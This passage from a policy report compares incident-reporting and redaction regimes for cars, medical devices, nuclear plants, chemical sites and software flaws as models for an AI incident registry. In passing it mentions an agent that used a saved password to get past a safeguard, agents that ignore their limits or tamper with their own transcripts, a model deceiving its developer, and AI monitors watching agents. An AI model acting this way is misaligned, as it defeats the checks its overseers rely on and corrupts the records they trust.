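Robusto would give the job to NIST, for much the same reason that the FAA turned to NASA. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, it has AI expertise, and it already runs a national database of software flaws. He also points to its good relations with industry, including a safety consortium of nearly 300 members. Those relations might persuade companies to report, but they could make outsiders trust what NIST chose to publish less.

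NIST also looks less like NASA now that it shares its guidance on incidents with the NSA, an intelligence agency. A company or engineer sending a report to NIST would want to know whether the NSA or the White House could read it. Congress could address this concern by barring NIST from passing on names, except in cases like the accidents and crimes that NASA refers to other agencies.

Under SAFE's draft, governance is meant to be neutral, so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. But according to Accascina, governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and international public institutions would have no role. He compares this with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 American plan for private-sector leadership and did not gain the international legitimacy it needed until 2016. To avoid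 a similar delay, he proposes letting bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations help define incident categories, design tests and distribute de-identified lessons.

He would not give them a veto or access to confidential reports. His plan could make SAFE's lessons more useful in poorer countries, but it wouldn't create the public body for receiving reports that he says is missing. Companies in the alliance would still read accounts of their competitors' failures.

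A reporting scheme may attract few reports even if a neutral party receives them. NASA is the independent third party for railways too, but railway workers can use the scheme only if their employer has signed an agreement with the rail regulator, and few companies have. Pilots can report to NASA without asking anyone. An AI scheme should probably follow the aviation model and accept reports from employees whether or not their company takes part.

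The recipient would also need people who could understand the reports. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and two of them can read a pilot's account in a few minutes. The records of an AI incident can be far longer, as they were in the Hugging Face case. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their agents because people can't read so much data. A public agency would face the same problem with far fewer engineers. It would have to either use AI for much of its screening, or ask companies for short accounts and request the logs only when an account seemed inconsistent.

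## Car crashes and medical devices: files the public can download

Two American regulators let anyone download individual incident reports that name the company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) releases reports of crashes involving cars that drive themselves or help the driver. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases reports of medical devices that hurt patients or malfunctioned. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require anything as detailed. But companies choose to hide certain fields in NHTSA's reports, and the FDA kept millions of reports out of its public file by letting companies send them elsewhere.

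### Which crashes companies have to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 because it was getting too little timely information about crashes involving vehicles with driving automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles.

The order covers driver assistance and automated driving. Driver assistance, or "Level 2", steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is its "Full Self-Driving", despite its name. Automated driving, Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. The order lists by name the carmakers, software developers, suppliers and fleet operators that must report.

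NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to turn the system on counts too. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
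| --- | --- | --- |
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report on this ground alone | 5 days |
| Only property damage, usually over $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

Cheaper damage also counts if the automated vehicle was the only one in the crash or if it struck another vehicle or object.

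The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which NHTSA defines broadly enough to include an unverified customer complaint, news story or lawsuit. This is stricter than New York's AI law, where the deadline doesn't start until the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. NHTSA's fines are also much larger than those in the state AI laws, at up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

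The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. As Mondaq explains, it replaced a one-day deadline with the five-day one, and companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to disclose. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version dropped some reporting requirements and did little about companies that under-report.

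Another change could leave some information out of the file. Before 2025, a carmaker and its software supplier might both have had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless the second company has materially different information. This reduces duplicates, but the second company has to judge for itself whether its information is different enough to report.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on continuing to collect the reports for another three years, in a Federal Register notice that summarises the 2025 changes. Consumer Reports supported the extension in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, but complained that companies can redact critical details. The current order expires in April 2028.

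### What the columns show

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the columns, lists 137 of them. It describes the form that companies used until June 2025, and the current form is shorter. These are the columns that matter most for sanitisation:

| Information | What readers get | Who removes the rest |
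| --- | --- | --- |
| Company, make, model and year | Everything | Nobody |
| Vehicle identification number | The first 11 of 17 characters | NHTSA |
| Date | Month and year | NHTSA |
| Place | City, state and type of road, but not the address | NHTSA |
| Speed, movement and airbags | Everything | Nobody |
| Evidence that exists, such as video or a police report | Whether it exists | Nobody |
| Police officer's name and contact details | Nothing | NHTSA |
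| Version of the driving software | Depends on the company | The company |
| Whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for | Depends on the company | The company |
| Narrative of the crash | Depends on the company | The company, and NHTSA for personal details |

NHTSA withholds the end of the vehicle identification number because it could be used to find the owner, but gives each car a unique substitute number. Readers can then see that the same car has crashed twice without learning who owns it. An AI registry could assign a substitute number in the same way to an unreleased model, such as the one that goes by different names in the accounts of the Hugging Face attack.

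Readers can usually also tell who removed something, because one label means the company has claimed confidentiality and two others mean NHTSA has taken out personal details. Companies must update their more serious reports when they learn something important. Each update becomes a new version under the same report number, so readers can compare versions.

The file still can't show which company's cars are safest, as NHTSA warned when it first released the data in June 2022. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer within minutes, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous. AI developers will have the same problem, since the ones that monitor their agents most closely will have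 the most to report.

### How a company hides a narrative

NHTSA decided in advance that almost nothing on the form can be confidential business information. It reasoned that police reports and public crash databases already contain most of these facts. In the order, NHTSA tells companies that it intends to publish them and does not promise to keep them secret. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its "operational design domain" (the conditions the system was built for), and the narrative.

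To claim one of the first two, a company ticks a box, and the web form replaces the answer with a redaction label. For the narrative, the company must also put brackets around the words it wants to hide. It then emails NHTSA's chief counsel a letter with its legal reasons, a signed certificate, and two copies of the report, one complete and one redacted. Under the order, claims should be "narrowly tailored".

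According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds information that a company claims is confidential until the chief counsel has ruled on the claim. Neither that page nor the order gives the chief counsel a deadline. The guide to the columns warns that a redacted software version doesn't mean NHTSA has accepted the company's claim. In practice, the company redacts its own record, and officials may or may not check the claim.

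Most companies make little use of this. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, reports that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their driver-assistance narratives, while Tesla redacts 99.9% of its own, along with the software version and operating conditions. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, is openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, but anyone can check its count against the spreadsheet.

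Tesla also files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes so far, so its choice to withhold narratives has removed most of them from the file. An average across companies would miss this, because nearly every company publishes its narratives. Tesla's share of the reports doesn't show that its system is worse than others, and Electrek thinks that Tesla's cars have driven the most miles with driver assistance on.

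Tesla has taken the same approach to other documents. In March 2026, it sent NHTSA a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covering all the marked information in its answers about eight reported incidents. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that when NHTSA asked 21 questions about the Cybercab, Tesla's new robotaxi, the public version of the reply contained no information.

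### What Tesla's hidden narratives turned out to contain

People outside a company usually can't find out whether a redaction was justified, but they can for Tesla's robotaxi crashes. For most of a year, Tesla redacted the narrative in every robotaxi crash report, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs. In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of all 17 reports with the narratives restored. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes each crash.

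Most of the information Tesla had hidden was harmless to the company. In six of the 17 crashes, someone else hit a stationary Tesla. One was hit by a city bus and another by a human-powered taxi in the bike lane. In a different crash, a dog ran into a Tesla and was later seen running away. Several of the others were embarrassing but minor, such as one in which a Tesla backed into an electrical pole at 1 mph.

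The narratives also changed who appeared responsible for some crashes. In July 2025, after a robotaxi's software stopped, a remote human operator took over and drove the car up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. A reader who saw only the open columns would probably have blamed the software. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade. These two cases are arguably the most useful in the set, because they show a danger in the backup system that someone studying only the software would miss.

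At least some robotaxi narratives have remained readable since then. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report from Dallas. According to the report's columns, the car hit a "fixed object" and somebody was hurt badly enough to go to hospital. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

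Tesla had argued in court that competitors could use the crash data to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, The Drive reported in 2025. A competitor could probably learn little from the story of the fence or the pothole. But a rival with thousands of narratives and their software versions might be able to work out which weaknesses Tesla had fixed and when. That is a reasonable argument for hiding some version numbers, but a much weaker one for hiding every narrative.

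### What researchers can no longer learn

Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a crash happened before or after an update meant to prevent it. Outside readers also need the operating conditions to tell whether the system failed at its job or the driver used it on the wrong kind of road, and they often need the narrative to tell what the car did.

In two of the fatal crashes that Electrek has examined, in Florida and Arizona, a Tesla with driver assistance on was standing still in a live highway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind. Florida troopers said they couldn't explain why the car had stopped. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in both cases. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars. If the software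 did, other owners are at risk, whereas crashes caused by drivers stopping, perhaps because they were ill, would be weak evidence about the software.

Electrek re-identified these crashes by converting the time in Tesla's report to local time, looking for a fatal crash in the same city and month with the same kind of car, and checking that only one matched. By October it had matched nine deaths to news stories. None of the stories had mentioned driver assistance, and in one Ohio case the local news had called the car only "a sedan".

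NHTSA hides the day and the street to protect people's privacy, but a determined reader can still find the name of someone who died. The redactions also go too far by hiding the cause of the crash, which other drivers have the most reason to want to know. Some of Electrek's matches could be mistaken, and a system that was on didn't necessarily cause the crash. But if the narratives were public, journalists would have less reason to try to identify the victims.

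### The courts and the habit of secrecy

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the hidden data, and a federal judge in Washington ruled in March 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of Freedom of Information Act cases, reports that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's software versions and narratives. The judge also found that NHTSA had been wrong to redact information from other manufacturers and hadn't yet shown that publishing Tesla's operating conditions would do foreseeable harm. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) adds that the judge expected releasing the software versions and narratives to harm Tesla competitively.

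The judge held that the test is how the particular company customarily treats its information, and that industry practice doesn't decide the question. The fact that other carmakers publish their narratives therefore didn't help the newspaper. This reasoning should worry anyone designing an AI incident file, because it gives a company that has always kept everything secret a better claim to confidentiality than one that has been open.

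The judge also found that Tesla could reasonably rely on secrecy because NHTSA had "routinely" granted the company's requests, with few exceptions. The Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises an earlier ruling, from September 2025, in which the judge let NHTSA withhold other Tesla records partly because the agency had promised to keep them secret.

NHTSA had also withheld the exact location of crashes, citing privacy. The judge found this argument less persuasive, calling the privacy interest "barely greater than de minimis" (almost too small to matter), but asked for more information before deciding.

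NHTSA's rule is better than California's or New York's in one respect, because it names the few fields that can be confidential, whereas the states let AI developers redact their published frameworks on broad grounds as long as they explain why. But who decides on a redaction matters as much as the rule. NHTSA's narrow rule hasn't produced an open file, because the company first decides what to redact and nothing requires anyone to review that decision.

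An AI regulator could fix most of this before receiving its first report. It could publish a field by default if it hasn't ruled on a company's confidentiality claim within, say, 60 days. Staff might approve claims carelessly to meet the deadline, so the regulator should publish its rulings too. It could also refuse claims that cover a whole narrative and require the company to supply a short public version. The first year is especially important because if officials grant every request while they are busy setting up the system, companies may later argue in court that they relied on that practice.

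### MAUDE, the FDA's file of device reports

The FDA itself redacts the reports in its medical device database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days, or within five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and nursing homes must also report such deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries too, usually to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

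Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This is the kind of mandatory near-miss rule that GovAI wants for AI. It has produced a very large number of reports, as the Frontier Model Forum would expect, and the FDA's attempt to reduce that number led to the problems described below.

Before it publishes a report, the FDA must remove:

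- trade secrets and confidential commercial information
- personal and medical information that would invade someone's privacy, including the serial numbers of implanted devices
- the names of outsiders who reported voluntarily

It generally can't reveal which hospital filed a report either. The manufacturer's name and the device's brand stay in. Where staff have deleted something, the text often shows why with a short code for the Freedom of Information Act exemption they used, "(b)(4)" for trade secrets or "(b)(6)" for privacy.

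This would suit the pharmacy case well. The public would learn which company's agent had cancelled the insulin and could look for the same failure elsewhere, without learning which hospital had left a password where the agent could find it. In car crashes, the equivalent of the hospital is a private driver, whom journalists can often find.

The law also bars the use of a hospital's mandatory report as evidence in a private lawsuit, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. Manufacturers don't get this protection, but under FDA rules, filing a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. Congress could borrow existing wording if it wanted to protect AI incident reports. It would have to decide whether an AI developer is more like the hospital or the manufacturer, and the manufacturer seems the closer match.

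The FDA warns users not to calculate rates from MAUDE or use it to compare devices, for much the same reasons NHTSA gives. Reports can also be late, biased or wrong, the FDA often hasn't verified them, and a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault. These warnings are sensible, but they all concern the quality of the reports in the database, and for about twenty years the bigger problem was that other reports were missing from it.

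### The reports that weren't in the file

FDA rules let the agency exempt a manufacturer from the usual reporting requirements or give it a different way to comply. In the late 1990s, the FDA began using this power for well-understood problems with certain devices. The manufacturer could periodically send a spreadsheet with one line per event instead of a full report on each. The agency called this "alternative summary reporting".

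The change was intended to save paperwork, which was reasonable. An analyst who has read ten reports of a familiar fault learns little from reading ninety more, and could spend the time looking for new problems. But the spreadsheets went into an internal FDA database and the individual reports never appeared in MAUDE, so the change also limited what the public could see.

Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News exposed the scale of the programme in March 2019 in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*. She found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to the internal database since 2016. Her main example was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue inside the body. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

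The FDA had described the programme in official documents, but many people who depended on MAUDE didn't know about it, and a former head of the FDA told Jewett that he hadn't known about it either. One surgeon had searched MAUDE after a stapler jammed during an operation and found few similar cases, which suggested that the problem was rare. But when he surveyed other surgeons, more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

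The FDA ended the programme in 2019, and that June it released the old data as downloadable files covering about 5.7 million incidents since 1999. Researchers could now count the incidents, but the spreadsheet entries were much less useful than full reports because the FDA had told manufacturers not to write narratives. In 2021, the FDA moved surgical staplers for internal use out of its lowest-risk class and set stricter requirements for them, which suggests that the incident counts mattered.

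The FDA still lets manufacturers combine reports of some malfunctions under a separate programme that it set up in 2018. Each summary goes into MAUDE with the number of events it covers, and deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. The programme reduces repetitive paperwork and still lets readers see how often a device failed.

An AI incident file will soon face the same pressure. If companies really have found tens of thousands of agent incidents, officials won't want to read a full report on each. A periodic summary of minor incidents, much as Arnold and Llerena suggest, is an obvious answer. But an exemption from full reporting can empty a public file without outsiders noticing, because a report that was never in the file leaves no gap or redaction label.

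California's option to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own could work this way, because incidents in the state's annual summary might then fall suddenly for reasons unrelated to safety. The summary should at least list any substitute rule and the number of developers using it. A regulator that grants exemptions could publish a list of them, each with an end date, and add a line to the main file for each batch of exempted reports, giving the company, the type of failure and the number of events. None of this would reveal a trade secret, and with it a surgeon in 2016 could have seen that the 84 stapler reports were a tiny part of the total.

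## Nuclear plants, chemical sites and software flaws: withholding what helps an attacker

A full account of a gap in a nuclear plant's defences, a chlorine tank near a city or a flaw in a popular program could help an attacker, whereas a report of a robotaxi backing into a pole doesn't help anyone cause another crash. People in these three fields still publish a good deal about what goes wrong, and their ways of withholding the rest would suit different parts of an AI incident record.

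### Two reports for one nuclear event

When something goes wrong at an American nuclear plant, the operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour for an emergency and within four or eight hours for most lesser events. The NRC posts a short notice online, usually within days, naming the plant and the employee who called. For many of these events, the operator then has 60 days to write a longer report on the cause and the repairs, and the NRC publishes that report too.

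In 2018 the industry's trade association petitioned the NRC to drop the quick notices for anything short of an emergency. According to NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), companies said that the notices contain too little information to act on and that they learn more from the longer reports, inspections and a private industry database. They are probably right about their own needs, but people living near a reactor may want to know within a week that it shut down, even if the explanation takes two months. Three kinds of event require a notice but have no matching longer report, so without the notice the public might never hear of them. The NRC has since proposed changing the rule.

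The longer report contains what engineers need, and the notice can be very short. Under the NRC rules on physical attacks, an operator has to give only the plant's name, the type of attack and whether it is imminent, in progress or over, and may call the police first. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similarly short first notice for AI companies.

### Gaps with a label

The records that the NRC doesn't routinely release include security details, company secrets, personal data, allegations, investigations and information from other governments. Staff who make a document non-public in the agency's electronic library have to enter a code for the reason.

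Sometimes the public can still see that a withheld document exists. NRC's *Forwards revised reporting procedure of security events* (2024) is a catalogue entry for a letter that came with a revised security procedure. The entry notes that the NRC has withheld the procedure and cites the regulation it relied on. A journalist can learn from the entry that the procedure exists and which rule to challenge, and nothing in it would help a saboteur. The EU's AI database doesn't give the public even this much information about police systems, and California can leave an incident out of its annual summary without telling anyone. Both could label these gaps with little effort.

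A label doesn't stop officials from withholding too much. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC took its whole website offline to review it. Critics later accused its staff of hiding documents on fire protection and emergency planning even when the plants hadn't asked for secrecy. Some of those documents supported changes to a plant's licence that residents had a right to contest. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but are rarely criticised for withholding something harmless. AI regulators will have the same incentive, so an outsider should occasionally check a sample of what they have withheld.

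### A restricted file with a public digest

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run a shared database of events at nuclear plants worldwide. National authorities submit the reports, and the agencies let only participating governments and nuclear organisations read them. This restriction is meant to encourage countries to describe their failures more frankly than they would if the reports went straight to the press.

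The IAEA and NEA publish a public digest of lessons from their event reporting system every few years. The first covered 1996 to 1999, according to the 2012 to 2014 edition. The seventh draws on 246 reports from 2015 to 2017. That is about one report a year for every five of the world's roughly 440 reactors, so the system holds only a selection of events. The digest groups the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight.

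This is a better model for California and New York than a page of totals, because regulators can use a digest to explain what failed and what other operators should change without saying where it happened. It also suits an industry with few companies, since mixing several years of cases makes each one harder to trace. However, readers can't check the lessons against the original reports, and they have to wait a long time for the digest. A digest of AI incidents from three years ago would mostly describe models no longer in use. AI regulators would need to publish at least once a year, which would leave fewer cases to mix in each digest.

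### A severity scale

The public can learn how bad an event was from a single number, without any technical detail. In 1990 the IAEA and the NEA introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with severity increasing roughly tenfold at each step. Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7.

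Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and how many layers of protection failed. The last criterion lets them rate near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, but the incident still counts as a level 3.

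An AI scale could work the same way. The incident in which the pharmacy agent used a saved password could get a low rating because the agent defeated a safeguard, even though the insulin arrived. California's summary would then show the public how close each near miss came to causing harm, and the rating would not help an attacker.

INES has weaknesses that would be worse for AI. Countries rate their own events and can rate them too low at first. Japan first rated Fukushima a 4, raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. The top level also covers a very wide range. It includes both Chernobyl and Fukushima, which released perhaps a tenth as much radiation. Raters can at least measure radiation, but they have no comparable unit for an agent that breaks into another company or a model that deceives its developer. The American agencies that wrote the October guidance on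 control incidents have left a common scoring method for later. If developers rate their own incidents in the meantime, they will probably rate most of them as minor.

### The fight over worst-case scenarios

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American chemical companies to plan for accidents. The operator of each plant with large amounts of a dangerous chemical had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan by 21 June 1999, according to an EPA (1999) fact sheet. The plan includes a worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the plant's largest tank empties in ten minutes in nearly still air, then works out how far the gas would travel and how many people live within that distance.

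The EPA planned to put the scenarios online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could use them to sort about 15,000 plants by the number of people each might kill. Environmental groups and many residents replied that people living close enough to be harmed had a right to know the risk. They could use the information to prepare, decide where to live or press the company to store less chlorine. Disclosure seemed to have reduced pollution before. Factories have had to disclose their toxic emissions since the late 1980s, and the reported totals fell by almost half over roughly the next decade, although it's hard to say how much of that was due to disclosure.

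Supporters of publication also pointed out that chemical tanks are rarely secret. They can often be seen from the road, and the EPA publishes the method for calculating how far a gas would spread. This is a good argument for publishing a single plant's records, but a weaker one for publishing a national database, which would save an attacker the work of comparing thousands of plants. Combining records usually protects the people in them, but here it would have created most of the danger. A file of AI test results could have the same problem, because an attacker could look up which model was the easiest to misuse.

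Congress settled the dispute with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The law stopped officials from giving the public the worst-case sections except under new rules, as EPA and FBI (1999) explained to plants, but companies could still publish their own scenarios. It also exempted many sellers of propane and similar fuels from filing plans, which helps explain its popularity. An earlier House bill on fuels had 145 co-sponsors, according to the Congressional Record. One supporter said the compromise would keep local citizens informed "while at the same time protecting our national security".

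Most plants also had to hold a public meeting about their scenarios by 1 February 2000, with an exception for the lowest-risk group, according to *New Requirements For Some POTWs to Hold Public Meetings* (1999), a notice from NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities. A meeting reaches the people most at risk and is little use to someone comparing plants across the country. But it happens only once, so people who moved in later would have missed it.

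### Reading rooms

EPA and DOJ, the Department of Justice, proposed rules for access in April 2000, and the final version followed in August (EPA and DOJ's fact sheet (2000) announced it). The result was an unusually detailed form of tiered access:

| Reader | What they can see |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone online | Technical assumptions such as wind speed and terrain, but not the distance or the number of people at risk |
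| Anyone with an address to check | Whether a worst-case release could reach that address |
| A visitor to a federal reading room | Full scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus every plant that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works |
| An approved researcher | Scenarios with the plants' names, but no right to pass them on |
| Officials and emergency planners | Full scenarios for official use |

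The government had to provide at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Visitors show identification and sign in. They can take notes but can't photocopy or remove the documents.

The limits are well matched to the danger. A resident can learn about the plant down the road in one visit, while one person looking up ten plants a month would need about 125 years to get through all 15,000. A group could split up the work and share notes, so the rooms slow copying but don't prevent it. They also make access harder for everyone else, because the nearest room may be hours away and a worker who wants to check on their own employer may not like signing a government register.

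Public access to the rest of the plans has changed repeatedly. The EPA removed much of this material from its website after September 2001, and outside groups then obtained parts through freedom of information requests and published them. In 2024 the agency opened an online search tool for the less sensitive parts, but took it down in April 2025. The reading rooms remain the main official way for the public to see a full worst-case scenario. Public access to a registry of AI incidents could be just as unstable if it depends on an agency's choices rather than on the law.

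Secrecy also doesn't remove the chlorine itself. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Washington's main sewage plant, Blue Plains, replaced its chlorine gas with a safer chemical. This protected the city from accidents as well as attacks, and left much less information to withhold. Fear of terrorism seems to have prompted the change, so it doesn't prove that publication works. But it does show that a regulator who receives an alarming scenario should ask whether the company can remove the danger before deciding who may read about it.

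### Europe's anonymous accident reports

The EU runs a public database of chemical accidents called eMARS. National authorities must report major accidents within a year, and other countries can contribute voluntarily. An accident qualifies if it causes a death, a large spill or a large evacuation. Authorities should also report near misses of particular technical interest, even if they meet none of the numerical thresholds.

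The public version is shorter than the one officials see and leaves out the plant's name and location, but it can describe the substances, the sequence of events, the causes, the emergency response and the lessons. An engineer at another plant can learn what went wrong with a valve without knowing which plant it was in. The EU could do much the same for serious AI incidents, although its current law doesn't require it to publish anything about them.

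The anonymity is fairly weak for big accidents. Anyone who reads about an explosion at a British fuel depot in December 2005 can quickly identify it as Buncefield. Anonymity works better for a small leak that made no headlines. Most AI incidents known only to the developer would be similarly hard to identify, although there are so few developers that details about the model could still reveal which one was involved.

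### How a software flaw gets its number

Software engineers give a publicly disclosed flaw a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2023-24033, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.) Hundreds of organisations can assign the numbers, including software companies, researchers and government agencies. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the process is roughly this:

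1. An authorised organisation reserves a number for a flaw that somebody intends to disclose. The public record shows only that the number is reserved.
2. The researcher and the software company use the number in private while the company works on a fix.
3. Once the organisation makes the flaw public, it has 72 hours to publish a record naming at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw.
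4. If nobody discloses the flaw, the organisation has to reject the number.

An AI regulator could likewise issue a number when it first hears of an incident, and everyone could use that number while the details remained confidential.

Some CVE records have stayed blank for too long. Jericho (2021) explains in *The Rundown* that a record may still be marked "reserved" after a flaw is public, because the researcher or organisation forgot to tell MITRE, the nonprofit that administers the programme. The CVE Program responds by refusing more numbers to an organisation until it publishes its overdue records. This penalty is simple and needs no court, but it works only on organisations that want more numbers. It would not work on AI companies, which would rather not receive incident numbers.

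The software's maker usually gets the first chance to assign a number but can't veto one. If it refuses a request about a public flaw, or ignores one for 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether the flaw exists and can tell someone else to assign the number. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the record, which then carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation. This is fairer than NHTSA's system, where Tesla's redactions stand until an official reviews them.

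Flaws in AI products can get CVE numbers, since the rules don't let organisations refuse one just because the product uses AI. But the rules discourage numbers for products that were never publicly available, so flaws in a model that a company uses only internally would normally not qualify. CVE numbers are also for flaws that an attacker can exploit. They are a poor fit for an agent that ignores its limits when the software around it has no flaw, and regulators would need another numbering system for such cases.

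### Disclosure deadlines

For over a decade before Google's Project Zero existed, researchers who later joined the team, which hunts for serious software flaws, let software makers decide when to publish the flaws they found. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore told companies that it would publish each flaw after 90 days, whether or not they had a patch. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws, and companies had missed it for 95 of them, or 4.5%. This is good evidence that companies can meet deadlines, but it doesn't show how quickly they would have fixed the flaws without one.

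The team argued that publishing an unfixed flaw does little to help attackers, because a report usually describes one part of an attack, and people skilled enough to turn it into a working attack could usually find another way in.

AI has weakened that argument. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and that several people are more likely to find the same flaw. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. It has dropped this wait as a false comfort and now publishes on day 90 regardless. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For now, the new rule can delay publication. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, details of a flaw fixed on day 47 come out on day 90, whereas the old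 rule would have released them on day 77.

Companies that Project Zero consulted feared that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users while the companies were still improving their repair process. They also said it could push them to fix the team's reports ahead of more dangerous ones, or to give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Silvanovich accepted these points enough to phase in the change. But the case for 30 days depends heavily on how often attackers find a flaw that a researcher has already reported, and she gives no figure for this. If it happens rarely, the shorter deadline mostly gives attackers information they didn't have.

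Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar change. In January 2027, its 90-day limit drops to 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait after a patch before sharing full technical details, though for 30 days, down from 45. Silvanovich thinks severity shouldn't affect the deadline, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw, but Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for severe flaws, presumably because they do more harm until they are fixed. Anthropic's approach seems better for AI incidents, since officials will have too many minor cases to treat them all as urgent.

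### Announcing a secret before revealing it

A researcher can tell the public that a flaw exists well before describing it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) is a table showing who received each report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. One entry is for a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks, which the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An attacker learns very little from this, already knowing that macOS has flaws somewhere, but everyone can see whether Apple misses the deadline.

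Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company publishes a "commitment hash" for each flaw its models find in other people's software. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different string. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the details match what the company committed to earlier.

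Publishing hashes could solve a problem with the California and New York laws. These laws let AI companies redact their published safety frameworks if they keep the full text for five years, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has edited that text since. If the company had to publish a hash of the full version when it published the redacted one, an investigator could later check whether the text had changed. Officials could also publish hashes of incident reports. Companies and officials would need to add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and check each guess against the hash. A hash can't show that the original was accurate. Some of OpenAI's agents have tampered with their own transcripts, and a hash made after such tampering would only verify the tampered version.

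Outsiders have already used the ledger to check Anthropic's claims. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found in September that the company claimed 26,153 findings but had listed only 2,736 in its ledger. By November the total was 37,966, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported 629 as patched, on a dashboard that counts differently. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has an interest in the comparison, but it could make the comparison only because Anthropic had published a list whose entries could be counted.

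### The flood of 2026

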